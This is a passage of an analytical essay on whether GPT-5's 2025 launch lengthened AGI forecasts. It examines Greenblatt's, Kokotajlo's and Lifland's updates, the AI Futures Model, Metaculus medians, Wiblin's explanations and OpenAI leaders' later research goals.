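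The launch could still have made existing policies easier to defend. The clearest sign of this came at the end of the month, when Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable* pairs this with Ball's account that most people in the administration thought an explosion of self-improving AI was unlikely. Ball was describing an established view and did not attribute it to GPT-5. Krishnan's "now" suggests that something recent had settled the question, and in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5 was the only reason anyone had heard for thinking so.

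Whether Krishnan had a point depends on what he meant by "imminent". Mowshowitz accepted that GPT-5 made AGI within six months or a year look very unlikely, since it gave some idea of what OpenAI was working on. But an on-trend model proves almost nothing about the next several years, the period that matters for export controls or safety law. A commentator called Prinz added that the supposed proof depended on which model OpenAI chose to call "GPT-5". The company could have given that name to o3 four months earlier, or saved it for the experimental model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

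Outside government, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) named the launch as one of the biggest reasons technology executives had stopped talking about AGI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suspected they had stopped because it was a convenient way to avoid regulation. Kaymakci was sure that GPT-5 had revealed a plateau, and drew the opposite lesson to the one Sacks and Krishnan drew. He wanted compulsory audits and a federal board with the power to recall dangerous systems.

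## Whether forecasters moved to longer timelines, August 2025 to January 2026

Most of the people who concluded from GPT-5 that AGI was further off, such as Sriram Krishnan and Said Kaymakci, gave no dates, so nobody can tell how far they moved. A few forecasters published dates before and after the launch, and several explained why they changed their minds. During 2025, they moved their dates later by between a few months and three and a half years, but GPT-5 seems to account for only a small part of this.

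### Ryan Greenblatt's prediction

Greenblatt is the best-documented case, because he wrote down what he expected from GPT-5 a few weeks before its release. In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025), he recalled why he had thought progress might become very fast that year. AI companies were still using little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it quickly. OpenAI had perhaps not yet tried hard to train its models on long software projects. Larger pretraining runs might also start to produce gains, if the earlier ones had gone wrong for incidental reasons.

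He already had doubts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had been somewhat worse than this reasoning implied, no company had produced a much better model through pretraining, and OpenAI had released nothing substantially better than o3 at software engineering. He worried that his timelines still rested on "cached beliefs" that the year's evidence should have changed.

His median prediction for GPT-5 was a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours. He started from o3's horizon of about 1.5 hours and expected GPT-5 to come four months after o3. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, so this gave an estimate of three hours. He lowered it slightly because of early reports about GPT-5 and because METR's longest tasks might produce misleadingly low figures. From a result above six hours, two doublings beyond o3, he would have concluded that progress in software engineering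 was relatively fast and likely to stay so. He considered such a result plausible but unlikely.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 28 minutes less than Greenblatt had predicted. If horizons double every four months, that shortfall equals about one month of progress. METR's alternative figure, which leaves out failures caused by flawed tasks, is 2 hours 41 minutes, only 4 minutes less than he predicted.

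But an expected result can still change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a jump beyond six hours. She puts the chance of fully automated AI research by 2029 at 60% if the jump happens and 16% if it doesn't, so her overall probability is about 20%. When the new model turns out to be on trend, as she expected, her probability drops to 16% because the result rules out the scenario in which early dates were most likely. These numbers are invented, but Greenblatt was in this position in August 2025.

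### His update of 20 August

Thirteen days after the launch, Greenblatt published new probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development. He lowered his probability that it would happen by the start of 2029 to 15%, from about 25% at the start of the year. His probability for the start of 2033 fell less, from about 50% to 45%, so his median moved only a little past that date.

The fact that the first eight months of 2025 passed without full automation explains very little of that cut, because Greenblatt can hardly have expected it that soon.

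His reasoning starts from the 80% time horizon, which METR had put at about 25 minutes for GPT-5. He asked when models would complete month-long tasks with that reliability, since he thought AI research might then start to speed up substantially. A working month is about 167 hours:

167 × 60 / 25 ≈ 401, and log₂ 401 ≈ 8.6 doublings

Greenblatt expected each doubling to take around 170 days, so 8.6 doublings would take about four years, until August 2029. He was not very confident about extrapolating that far. Companies would probably be increasing their computing power more slowly by then, but the doublings might get shorter as models became more general.

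Greenblatt thought it would probably take about two more years to get from AI that could do month-long tasks to AI that could do all research engineering, the programming and running of experiments. Automating the rest of AI research might then take from three months to a year and a half. Adding these periods to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. This is close to his published median, although adding up typical values is not a proper way to find a median.

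The arithmetic also shows why full automation by 2029 had come to seem unlikely. To leave even a year for the remaining steps, models would have to manage month-long tasks by the start of 2028. Greenblatt calculated that this would require task length to double every 96 days, and he gave that a chance of about 25%. Even if it happened, he thought full automation within the following year was unlikely. If "unlikely" means less than 50%, this route accounts for less than 12.5 points of his 15% estimate, and the rest must come from other routes, such as a breakthrough that breaks the trend. He wrote that most scenarios with full automation before 2028 now seemed to require such a breakthrough.

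Greenblatt thought the same evidence also gave a reasonable argument for raising his 2033 probability. Progress in 2025 had been on trend or somewhat above it, which made it less likely that AI had reached a plateau shortly after GPT-4 and made him more confident in fairly fast progress over a longer period. But he thought the absence of a jump outweighed this argument.

Greenblatt suspected that all of 2025's acceleration had come at once with o3, and that progress since then had been closer to the older, slower rate. GPT-5 was a main piece of evidence about that later period. He also thought OpenAI had probably not built GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model, which suggested that the company saw weak returns from further pretraining.

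A reader of the Redwood Research blog (2025) asked Greenblatt whether he was changing his forecast too much because of a single release, since OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors rather than the most impressive one it could build. Greenblatt answered that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write up the year. He suggested that "my timeline updates from 2025 as of GPT-5" would have been a more accurate title for his post. His earlier post supports this, since it shows he was already considering longer timelines before he knew how good the model was.

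One reply to that earlier post gives a good reason not to read much into a few quiet months. In 2020 people could have predicted that companies would turn language models into chatbots for the mass market. By mid-2022 this hadn't happened, and some well-informed people wondered whether the technology had stalled. ChatGPT came out that November. Fast gains from reinforcement learning on software projects might likewise have been possible but delayed.

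### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. After several newspapers misreported their views, they published a history of their forecasts, with dates, in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

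| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's largest change, about a year and a half, appears in August. He announced it the day after talking with Greenblatt, whose analysis he recommended and broadly agreed with. He seems to have moved for much the same reason as Greenblatt, the evidence from the whole year. His record has no entry between April and August, so part of the change may have come before the launch.

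In November Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", but he didn't single out GPT-5. Users of Manifold, a prediction site that runs mostly on play money, were betting on whether he would publicly blame the year's new models for a longer timeline. One of them pointed out in *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) that he had been replying to a post about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, while also describing the industry as a whole.

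GPT-4.5 may have affected him more. In February 2025 he moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much work would remain once AI had mastered existing benchmarks. But he added that "the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions. This fits the recollection of another user on the same Manifold page, who remembered him saying that GPT-4.5 had influenced the change significantly, though indirectly.

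Lifland's record shows even less influence from GPT-5. In July, before the launch, he moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model and accounting for "downlift", presumably a reference to METR's trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He changed his forecast again in November because of early results from a new forecasting model.

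Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagreed largely about things GPT-5 could not settle. Both knew its scores and agreed on the direction of the change, but Kokotajlo's median was more than three years earlier. According to Greenblatt, they differed mainly over whether doublings would speed up sharply before models could reliably do month-long tasks. Kokotajlo put the chance that doublings would average twice the expected speed at around 35%, and Greenblatt put it at 10% or 15%. At that speed, the 8.6 doublings would take two years instead of four. Greenblatt also expected a longer wait between month-long tasks and automated research engineering.

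### The December 2025 model

The most widely reported lengthening came from a new forecasting model that the AI Futures Project published on 30 December. *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares it with the model behind *AI 2027*. The comparison uses a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a leading AI company would be if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster, and had 30 copies each.

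With Lifland's middle estimates for every setting, the older model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was faster than the last, or September 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second. The group broke down the five-year shift.

| What changed in the calculation | Approximate delay |
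|---|---|
| New estimates for various settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in a leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Allowance for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the first delay came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the group expected. This is the only part of the five years that the group attributes directly to the performance of new AI models, and GPT-5 was just one of them. The group also noted that it considered only the 80% horizon, which left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50%.

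The two-year delay came from correcting the older model's treatment of AI research. In that model, if AI help doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, so some of the extra speed is needed just to keep progress at its old rate. In the older model, AI also provided a lot of help long before it became a superhuman coder. If a superhuman coder speeds research up 16 times, for example, a model that puts half of this gain, in multiplicative terms, at the halfway point has AI speeding research up 4 times by then. The new model gives a lower figure for the years before a superhuman coder arrives. About half of that difference came from a bug in the older program.

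These corrections are good reasons to change a forecast, but they would have been just as valid if GPT-5 had been spectacular. They showed that the older forecasting model had been too optimistic all along, not that AI had slowed down in 2025.

Lifland had partly allowed for this in advance. In April 2025, one version of the older model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he put his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model was missing things. In December 2025 he put his median for the Automated Coder, the group's slightly different milestone, at mid-2032. His own view had moved by roughly two years, while the model's output had moved by up to five.

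The Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror made the change look larger than it was. They compared the year the group had once thought most likely with a date from the new model, and treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes well before the median, so the comparison exaggerated the delay. The group had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

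Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline mostly because he decided to trust the new forecasting model over his intuition. His comments on it show little disappointment with the AI systems themselves. He still felt intuitively that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, and that events would resemble *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two. He also kept a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would not have arrived by 2050.

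Kokotajlo had noticed that time horizons had been growing faster since 2024. METR's first estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released less than four months after GPT-5, was more than double GPT-5's. Kokotajlo leaned towards treating the faster growth as temporary, because he thought companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same pace. So he and Lifland were still moving their forecast dates later while the best measurements showed rapid improvement.

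### Metaculus

Rob Wiblin (2026), who presents the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. The question's demanding criteria include physically assembling a model car. Metaculus combines many people's forecasts but doesn't collect a reason for each change.

The forecast date had been unstable well before GPT-5. In February 2025, the date for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, so forecasters had apparently brought it forward by more than a year within weeks and then pushed it back by more than three and a half years. By December 2026, the date was April 2030 again.

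A second question, about a "weakly general" AI that only has to pass a short list of tests, has readings closer to the launch. On 18 July 2025 the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2 May 2027. On 30 October it was 17 October 2027. Two readings are not enough to tell whether the date jumped in August or drifted through the autumn, but any jump that lasted was probably less than six months.

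The passage of time could explain all of this movement. In July the forecasters put a 25% chance on dates before 28 December 2025. If they spread that chance evenly over the remaining months, about 16 of the 25 percentage points were on dates that had passed by 30 October. Removing those points and rescaling the rest would move the median to around the beginning of 2028, later than the date Metaculus showed. The calculation is rough because some forecasters may have believed that such a system already existed. Even so, the movement on this question is no sign that GPT-5 disappointed them.

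This explains only part of the change in forecasts on the harder question. The same arithmetic would move the February 2025 median from April 2030 to about the middle of 2032. The median actually moved to November 2033, which leaves a year or more unexplained. Some forecasters may have reacted to GPT-5, but they had plenty of other evidence to consider by January 2026.

### Wiblin's account of the swing

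Wiblin tried to explain why people who followed AI closely became so excited after o1 and o3, then more cautious in the second half of 2025. He did not list GPT-5 among the causes. He treated the belief that GPT-5 was a massive failure as a separate story, which was popular with journalists and academics but had little to do with the arguments of people in the industry.

The first cause Wiblin gives is that training models to reason improved them at fewer kinds of task than people had hoped. Companies had trained reasoning models on checkable work, mostly mathematics and code. Earlier post-training, which taught models to follow instructions, had helped with almost everything users asked for, so it was natural to hope that this training would too. The models got much better at mathematics and coding, but they still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company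 told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline, because it ruled out one way that progress could have been unexpectedly fast.

Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, gave a similar explanation in The Guardian's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He said many people had pushed their timelines out over the past year as they realised "how jagged AI performance is". GPT-5 fits that description because it made huge gains in telecom customer service and almost none in image understanding, but people had already been noticing the same unevenness in reasoning models for months.

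Another cause was the amount of computing power that long reasoning requires. The researcher Toby Ord analysed the available public figures and concluded that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to about a minute per question, but the world did not have enough chips for them to go to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. If most of the gain came from a step that companies could take only once, progress in 2026 would be slower.

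Wiblin later added a correction. Epoch AI had pointed out, in a response to Ord, that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Wiblin's original account already included an example of this. OpenAI spent $4,500 per question to pass the ARC-AGI puzzles in late 2024 and matched the result a year later for $11. Thinking time that is too expensive for the best models can become affordable quite soon, so the cost argument is a better case for a delay than for a lasting limit.

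Companies could instead spend more on reinforcement learning, which they pay for once rather than with every question. But a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction for every word it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then find out only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might teach a model a millionth as much per unit of computing power as pretraining does.

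Wiblin acknowledged in February 2026 that this estimate rests on thin data about early models such as o1 and o3. Several researchers had also told him that he was measuring the wrong benefit. Older models almost never completed software tasks that took people much more than 10 minutes, however long they were allowed to think, whereas reinforcement learning had produced models that could do tasks lasting hours. Even if reinforcement learning is inefficient, it may still be worth paying for if nothing else gives the same result.

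Wiblin's remaining technical cause is that models did not learn on the job. Altman had cited the same weakness when he said that GPT-5 was not AGI. Wiblin saw little progress on this in 2025. The launch may have drawn attention to the problem, but GPT-4 and o3 had it too.

Together these causes explain why informed people could become more cautious without thinking that AI had stalled. Wiblin was not very confident in this explanation, because companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an older method began to give diminishing returns. Individual forecasts also only partly support his claim that timelines generally ended up longer than they were before reasoning models appeared. Kokotajlo's timeline was longer than his early 2024 median of 2027, but Lifland only returned to the 2035 he had given in mid-2024.

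Wiblin also explains why a small setback can push a forecaster's median date for AGI back by much more than the setback itself. Until about 2028 to 2032, AI companies can grow quickly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from the rest of the economy. After that, there will be much less left to take, and a single model might cost $1 trillion to train. A forecaster who concludes that AGI will just miss this period has to allow for slower progress afterwards.

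### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

If AI had progressed more slowly in 2025 than well-informed people expected, their forecasts from the start of the year should have been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews 421 people's answers to a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. The respondents were bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

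| Test | Score when they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

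Human experts score 1 on RE-Bench. Some forecasters knew of o3's early results, 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Even so, AI met or beat the median forecast on four of the five tests. The year as a whole was not disappointing by the standards of forecasters who already expected AI to advance quickly.

These results cover models that came out after GPT-5, and the results available in August were less impressive. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5. Even the best score at the end of December was below 85%. People who relied on *AI 2027* had some reason to lengthen their timelines, but those who had given the survey's median answers had very little.

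The survey participants made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, which may explain part of the error. But revenue had grown about 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure, while many forecasters assumed it would double or triple.

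This complicates a popular explanation for the longer timelines. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it, models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expected. Yet customers were spending nearly twice as much on AI as a bullish group had predicted. Revenue doesn't show that a model can replace a worker, but such growth is hard to explain unless the models were becoming much more useful.

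Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected them later, so scores on these tests did little to show which group was right about AGI. Two people can predict the same score and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one thinks a high score means AI can nearly do the job and the other thinks the test leaves out most of what makes the job hard.

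### Forecasters who did not move

Anthropic publicly kept its forecast of transformative AI by the end of 2026, one of the earliest dates given by any major AI company. On 31 August, the commentator Prinz asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether the company still held that forecast. Clark replied that he continued to think things were "pretty well on track". Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*.

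Clark's answer shows that GPT-5 had not led Anthropic to announce a later date, though some people there may have become less confident. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt notes that the probability the company attached to its forecast is unclear. Some of its statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50%, so it could have kept using those words even if its estimate had fallen from, say, 70% to 55%.

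Greenblatt expected Anthropic's forecast to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. He still predicted that AI would be able to do far more in early 2027 than GPT-5 could. He thought it might roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies, and that it would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer who is new to the problem a full working day.

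## How OpenAI's leaders explained the launch and restated their goals, August to December 2025

OpenAI's leaders did not announce a later date for AGI after the launch. In August, Altman blamed the trouble with GPT-5 on how OpenAI had released it and on a shortage of chips. By the end of October, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were talking less about AGI and more about scientific discovery, and had given dates by which they hoped to automate AI research.

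### The dinner on 14 August

A week after the launch, Altman and several colleagues had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco and let them quote everything said before dessert. One reporter, in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, welcomed this unusual openness but thought OpenAI was clearly doing damage control.

Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," in a passage from The Verge reprinted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. He mainly meant the sudden removal of GPT-4o, which he had already restored for paying subscribers. OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade.

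Altman did not concede that the model itself was disappointing. According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he said that developer traffic had doubled within 48 hours and that scientists were finding they could finally do real research with GPT-5. The traffic is weak evidence of quality, because many developers try an important new model in its first days whether or not they end up liking it.

A bad rollout can't explain why well-informed reviewers such as Nathan Lambert and Peter Wildeford found the improvement incremental. Altman came closer to criticizing the model in October, when an anonymous viewer of a livestream asked whether he would admit that it was worse than the old one. He replied that it was worse "for your use case" but better for most users, and that future models should also improve for people who don't use AI for science or coding.

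### The shortage of chips

Altman's other explanation was that OpenAI had faced a "big GPU crunch", a shortage of the chips that train and run AI models. In a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted that August, Altman said the company could have made "another giant model" but would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it. He said OpenAI had instead tried to make a smart, useful model while keeping down the cost of inference, or running a trained model.

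If OpenAI's chips could produce a billion answers a day with a moderate-sized model, they could produce only 100 million with a giant model that needed ten times as much computation per answer. OpenAI would have to ration the giant model or charge far more for it. The company had already run into this problem with GPT-4.5, which it priced far above GPT-4o for developers and soon decided to withdraw.

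This account is consistent with the tight usage limits at launch and with Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. When Altman said in April 2023 that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending, VentureBeat had already suggested the cost of chips as a major reason, though it noted that he hadn't directly said so.

But Altman left out Orion, the giant model that OpenAI had already built and judged not good enough to release as GPT-5. Post-training also offered better returns than larger pretraining runs at the time, according to Epoch AI, so OpenAI might have built something like GPT-5 even with plenty of chips.

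The difference matters for forecasts because new data centres would make the next giant model practical if chips were the only obstacle, but would help less if larger pretraining runs had also become less worthwhile. In October, Pachocki said OpenAI was "definitely not done with that direction of research", meaning the work behind GPT-4.5. He expected to combine it with other methods and to have models "dramatically better than 4.5 on all axes", probably in 2026. His comments are consistent with a belief that the trouble with Orion could be fixed, but they were only a prediction.

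Altman also said at the dinner, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). An experimental OpenAI model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was some public evidence for this. In October, however, Pachocki said that OpenAI had not been "withholding something extremely crazy", and Altman said it was not "sitting on this giant thing". The Decoder took these remarks to mean that OpenAI had no complete system significantly more advanced than its public ones (*OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*).

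Both accounts can be true if the unreleased models were better only in some respects, or only moderately better. But anyone who heard the August remark could easily have thought those models were much further ahead than OpenAI's leaders described ten weeks later.

### "Saturated the chat use case"

At the dinner, Altman said, "The models have already saturated the chat use case," adding that they were "not going to get much better" and might even get worse. The remark sounded like an admission that progress was ending. CNBC's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025) ends with his words and doesn't explain why he thought the models might get worse.

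Altman had just rejected the idea that AI was hitting a wall. Axios quotes him as saying, immediately before the remark, "I think the models are still getting better at a rapid rate." After the remark he said that "The Turing test has passed", referring to the test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Mowshowitz therefore took him to mean that casual chat had little room left to improve, while coding, agents and reasoning had plenty. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* likewise contrasts chatbots with agents that carry out complex tasks over long periods.

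This is a sensible interpretation. GPT-4o already gives a fine pancake recipe, which a far more capable model can hardly improve on, but the more capable model may find a bug in a large program that GPT-4o would miss. Someone who only asks questions that GPT-4o already answers well could honestly report that AI had stopped improving.

Still, "saturated" was an exaggeration. In OpenAI's own tests, even the fast version of GPT-5 made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o, which should matter to ordinary users. And in October Altman promised models that would be "much much better" at writing, one of the most common uses of chatbots. His "saturated" remark was also convenient for OpenAI, because it implied that many users had found GPT-5 unimpressive only because their questions were too easy.

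Altman was already talking about GPT-6, which he said would arrive sooner after GPT-5 than GPT-5 had after GPT-4. That promise was easy to keep, because GPT-5 had taken 29 months, so GPT-6 could be released as late as December 2027. He also said that "People want memory", meaning a ChatGPT that remembers their preferences and routines. Memory was a product feature and had little to do with how intelligent the model would be.

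### AGI as "not a super useful term"

In the week of the launch, CNBC asked Altman whether GPT-5 brought the world any closer to AGI, and he replied, "I think it's not a super useful term." Days earlier, he had used the term himself, telling reporters that GPT-5 was "a significant fraction of the way to something very AGI-like", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*.

His reason was that companies and individuals define AGI differently. One definition he mentioned is AI that does "a significant amount of the work in the world", but he pointed out that the nature of work keeps changing. If AI takes over half of the tasks people do in 2025 and they move on to new ones, the same AI may do a much smaller share of the work in 2035 and no longer meet that definition.

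This is a good objection to the term, but it didn't answer the question. Altman said the "continuing exponential of model capability" was what mattered, but exponential growth has to be measured in something. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, called GPT-5 "incremental, not revolutionary" and told CNBC that companies should have to report their products' results on globally agreed measures.

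Altman's alternative was to talk about levels of progress. CNBC's report on the interview mentions this but quotes a remark from November 2024, when he said that asking whether something is or isn't AGI had become "too coarse as we get closer". OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale by July 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hold a conversation |
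| 2 | Solve problems as well as a human |
| 3 | Take actions as an agent |
| 4 | Help with invention |
| 5 | Do the work of an entire organization |

In January 2025 Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said some people would apply it to each of the five levels (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). In June he said the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter". He took this position before people were disappointed with GPT-5, though their disappointment gave him a strong reason to repeat it.

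The levels are more informative than a yes-or-no question, but AI need not reach them in order. By October Altman was crediting GPT-5 with tiny contributions to new science, which belong at level 4. Yet models still struggled to book a flight, a fairly easy job for a level 3 agent. The published outline also doesn't give a score that a model must reach to pass a level.

### Scientific discovery as the new measure

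Altman gave a fuller account of what he expected next on 17 October, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in front of an audience. He said GPT-3 had given people their first glimpse of a machine that could pass something like the Turing test, and GPT-5 was "the first moment where you see a glimmer of AI doing new science". He also said there was "a chance" that GPT-6 would be for science what the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been for conversation. Conversations with Tyler published the transcript as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

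Altman had made the same comparison about GPT-5 in March 2024. Now he applied it to GPT-6 and limited it to science. He also spoke only of a chance, which could be as low as 10%, so the claim would be much harder to prove wrong if GPT-6 turned out to be modest.

His evidence for the glimmer was thin. He described "very tiny things", such as posts saying that GPT-5 had worked something out, come up with a new idea or been "a useful collaborator on this paper". A model can be a useful collaborator just by checking algebra, which saves a scientist time but isn't a discovery. To judge such reports, other scientists would need to know exactly what the model contributed and whether anyone had found it before.

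Cowen asked what the head of a laboratory should do on the first morning with GPT-6. Altman suggested typing in the questions the lab was stuck on, in case the model proposed an idea or an experiment. This is quite a good test, because the lab can try the proposals and count how many work.

Altman didn't expect GPT-6 to replace the human experts who advise OpenAI on doing business in unfamiliar countries, and he said that scientific laboratories would not have it in 2025. But when Cowen asked how long it would be before AI ran 85% of a significant division of OpenAI, he answered "some small single-digit number of years".

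### September 2026 and March 2028

On 28 October, the day it announced a new corporate structure, OpenAI made its internal research goals public in a livestream (OpenAI, 2025). Pachocki said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would use a large amount of computing power and "meaningfully accelerate" its human researchers. By March 2028, he said, it wanted a "fully automated AI researcher", a system that could complete larger research projects by itself.

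Both men cautioned that OpenAI might miss the goals. Pachocki said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Altman called the goals "plausible" but said that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". He also wrote on X that "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

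The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* nevertheless described this as a "very specific prediction". A company may set a goal it has only a 30% chance of reaching, because an ambitious date makes people work faster. OpenAI gave no probabilities, so readers can't assume the dates were its median forecasts.

Pachocki used time horizons to show how far AI had come. He put the current models at "about five hours", based on contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, in which OpenAI's models had matched the best human competitors. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. Much of the gap probably arises because he counted a whole five-hour Olympiad session, in which competitors have three problems to solve and so an average of 1 hour 40 minutes for each. Contest problems are also self-contained and easy to mark, and AI does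 best on problems of that kind.

Neither man said on stage what a research intern would have to do to count as one. OpenAI's later definition included well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher "a few days". If that means three eight-hour days, the 50% time horizon would have to reach 24 hours by the end of September 2026:

- From METR's figure for GPT-5, log₂(24 / 2.28) ≈ 3.4 doublings in about 419 days, or one every 123 days.
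- From Pachocki's five hours, log₂(24 / 5) ≈ 2.3 doublings in about 337 days, or one every 149 days.

Both rates are close to METR's estimates of 131 to 165 days for models since 2023, so the first goal required progress to continue at roughly its recent pace but did not depend on a breakthrough. The calculation may understate the progress needed, because it uses a 50% success rate, which could be too low for an assistant meant to save researchers time.

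The second goal was far more ambitious. In August Ryan Greenblatt had given only a 15% chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, ten months after OpenAI's date. But a system that can carry out large projects alone may still fall short of that milestone if people remain better at choosing worthwhile projects. Without a definition of OpenAI's goal, it is impossible to say how far OpenAI and Greenblatt disagreed.

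While taking questions, Altman said it was "much more useful" to set a date for an automated researcher "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. He was right, but he and Pachocki had given a date without much of a definition. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, it relied on its own measurements.

When a viewer asked about GPT-6, Pachocki said that OpenAI had once closely tied product releases to the training of new models, but was no longer "coupling" them as tightly. That made it harder to judge the company's research by its product names, and a disappointing GPT-6 would not necessarily mean that the research was going badly. Altman said he did not know when OpenAI would use the name GPT-6, but he expected "huge steps forward" in ability within six months.

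### A retreat or more checkable claims?

Some of this looks like a retreat from overpromising. Altman had made sweeping claims about GPT-5 in July and August, but by October he was saying "a chance" and "plausible". Roytburg reports that at the dinner Altman had also agreed that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he called it the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Other technology leaders had also become more cautious. In April, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said AGI would arrive "within three to five years" (Fortune (2025)). By August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, according to the newsletter enlightenedspectator.

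But OpenAI's leaders did not start predicting later dates. In October Altman repeated his June prediction that AI might make small discoveries in 2026, and added that it might make "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. Pachocki thought superintelligence, which he described as systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes", might be less than a decade away. He expected people to look back on the current years as the transition to AGI.

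OpenAI had also committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure over many years. This is weaker evidence of what its leaders believed about AGI than it may seem. Altman had told the reporters in August that most of the new capacity was for running models, and a company that expects billions of daily users would need a lot of it even if AGI were decades away.

OpenAI's leaders therefore seem to have changed the kind of claims they made rather than their timeline. Altman became more careful about what any single model would do, and he and Pachocki gave two dates that outsiders could hold them to. Those dates are easier to test than Altman's description of GPT-5 as a step towards AGI.

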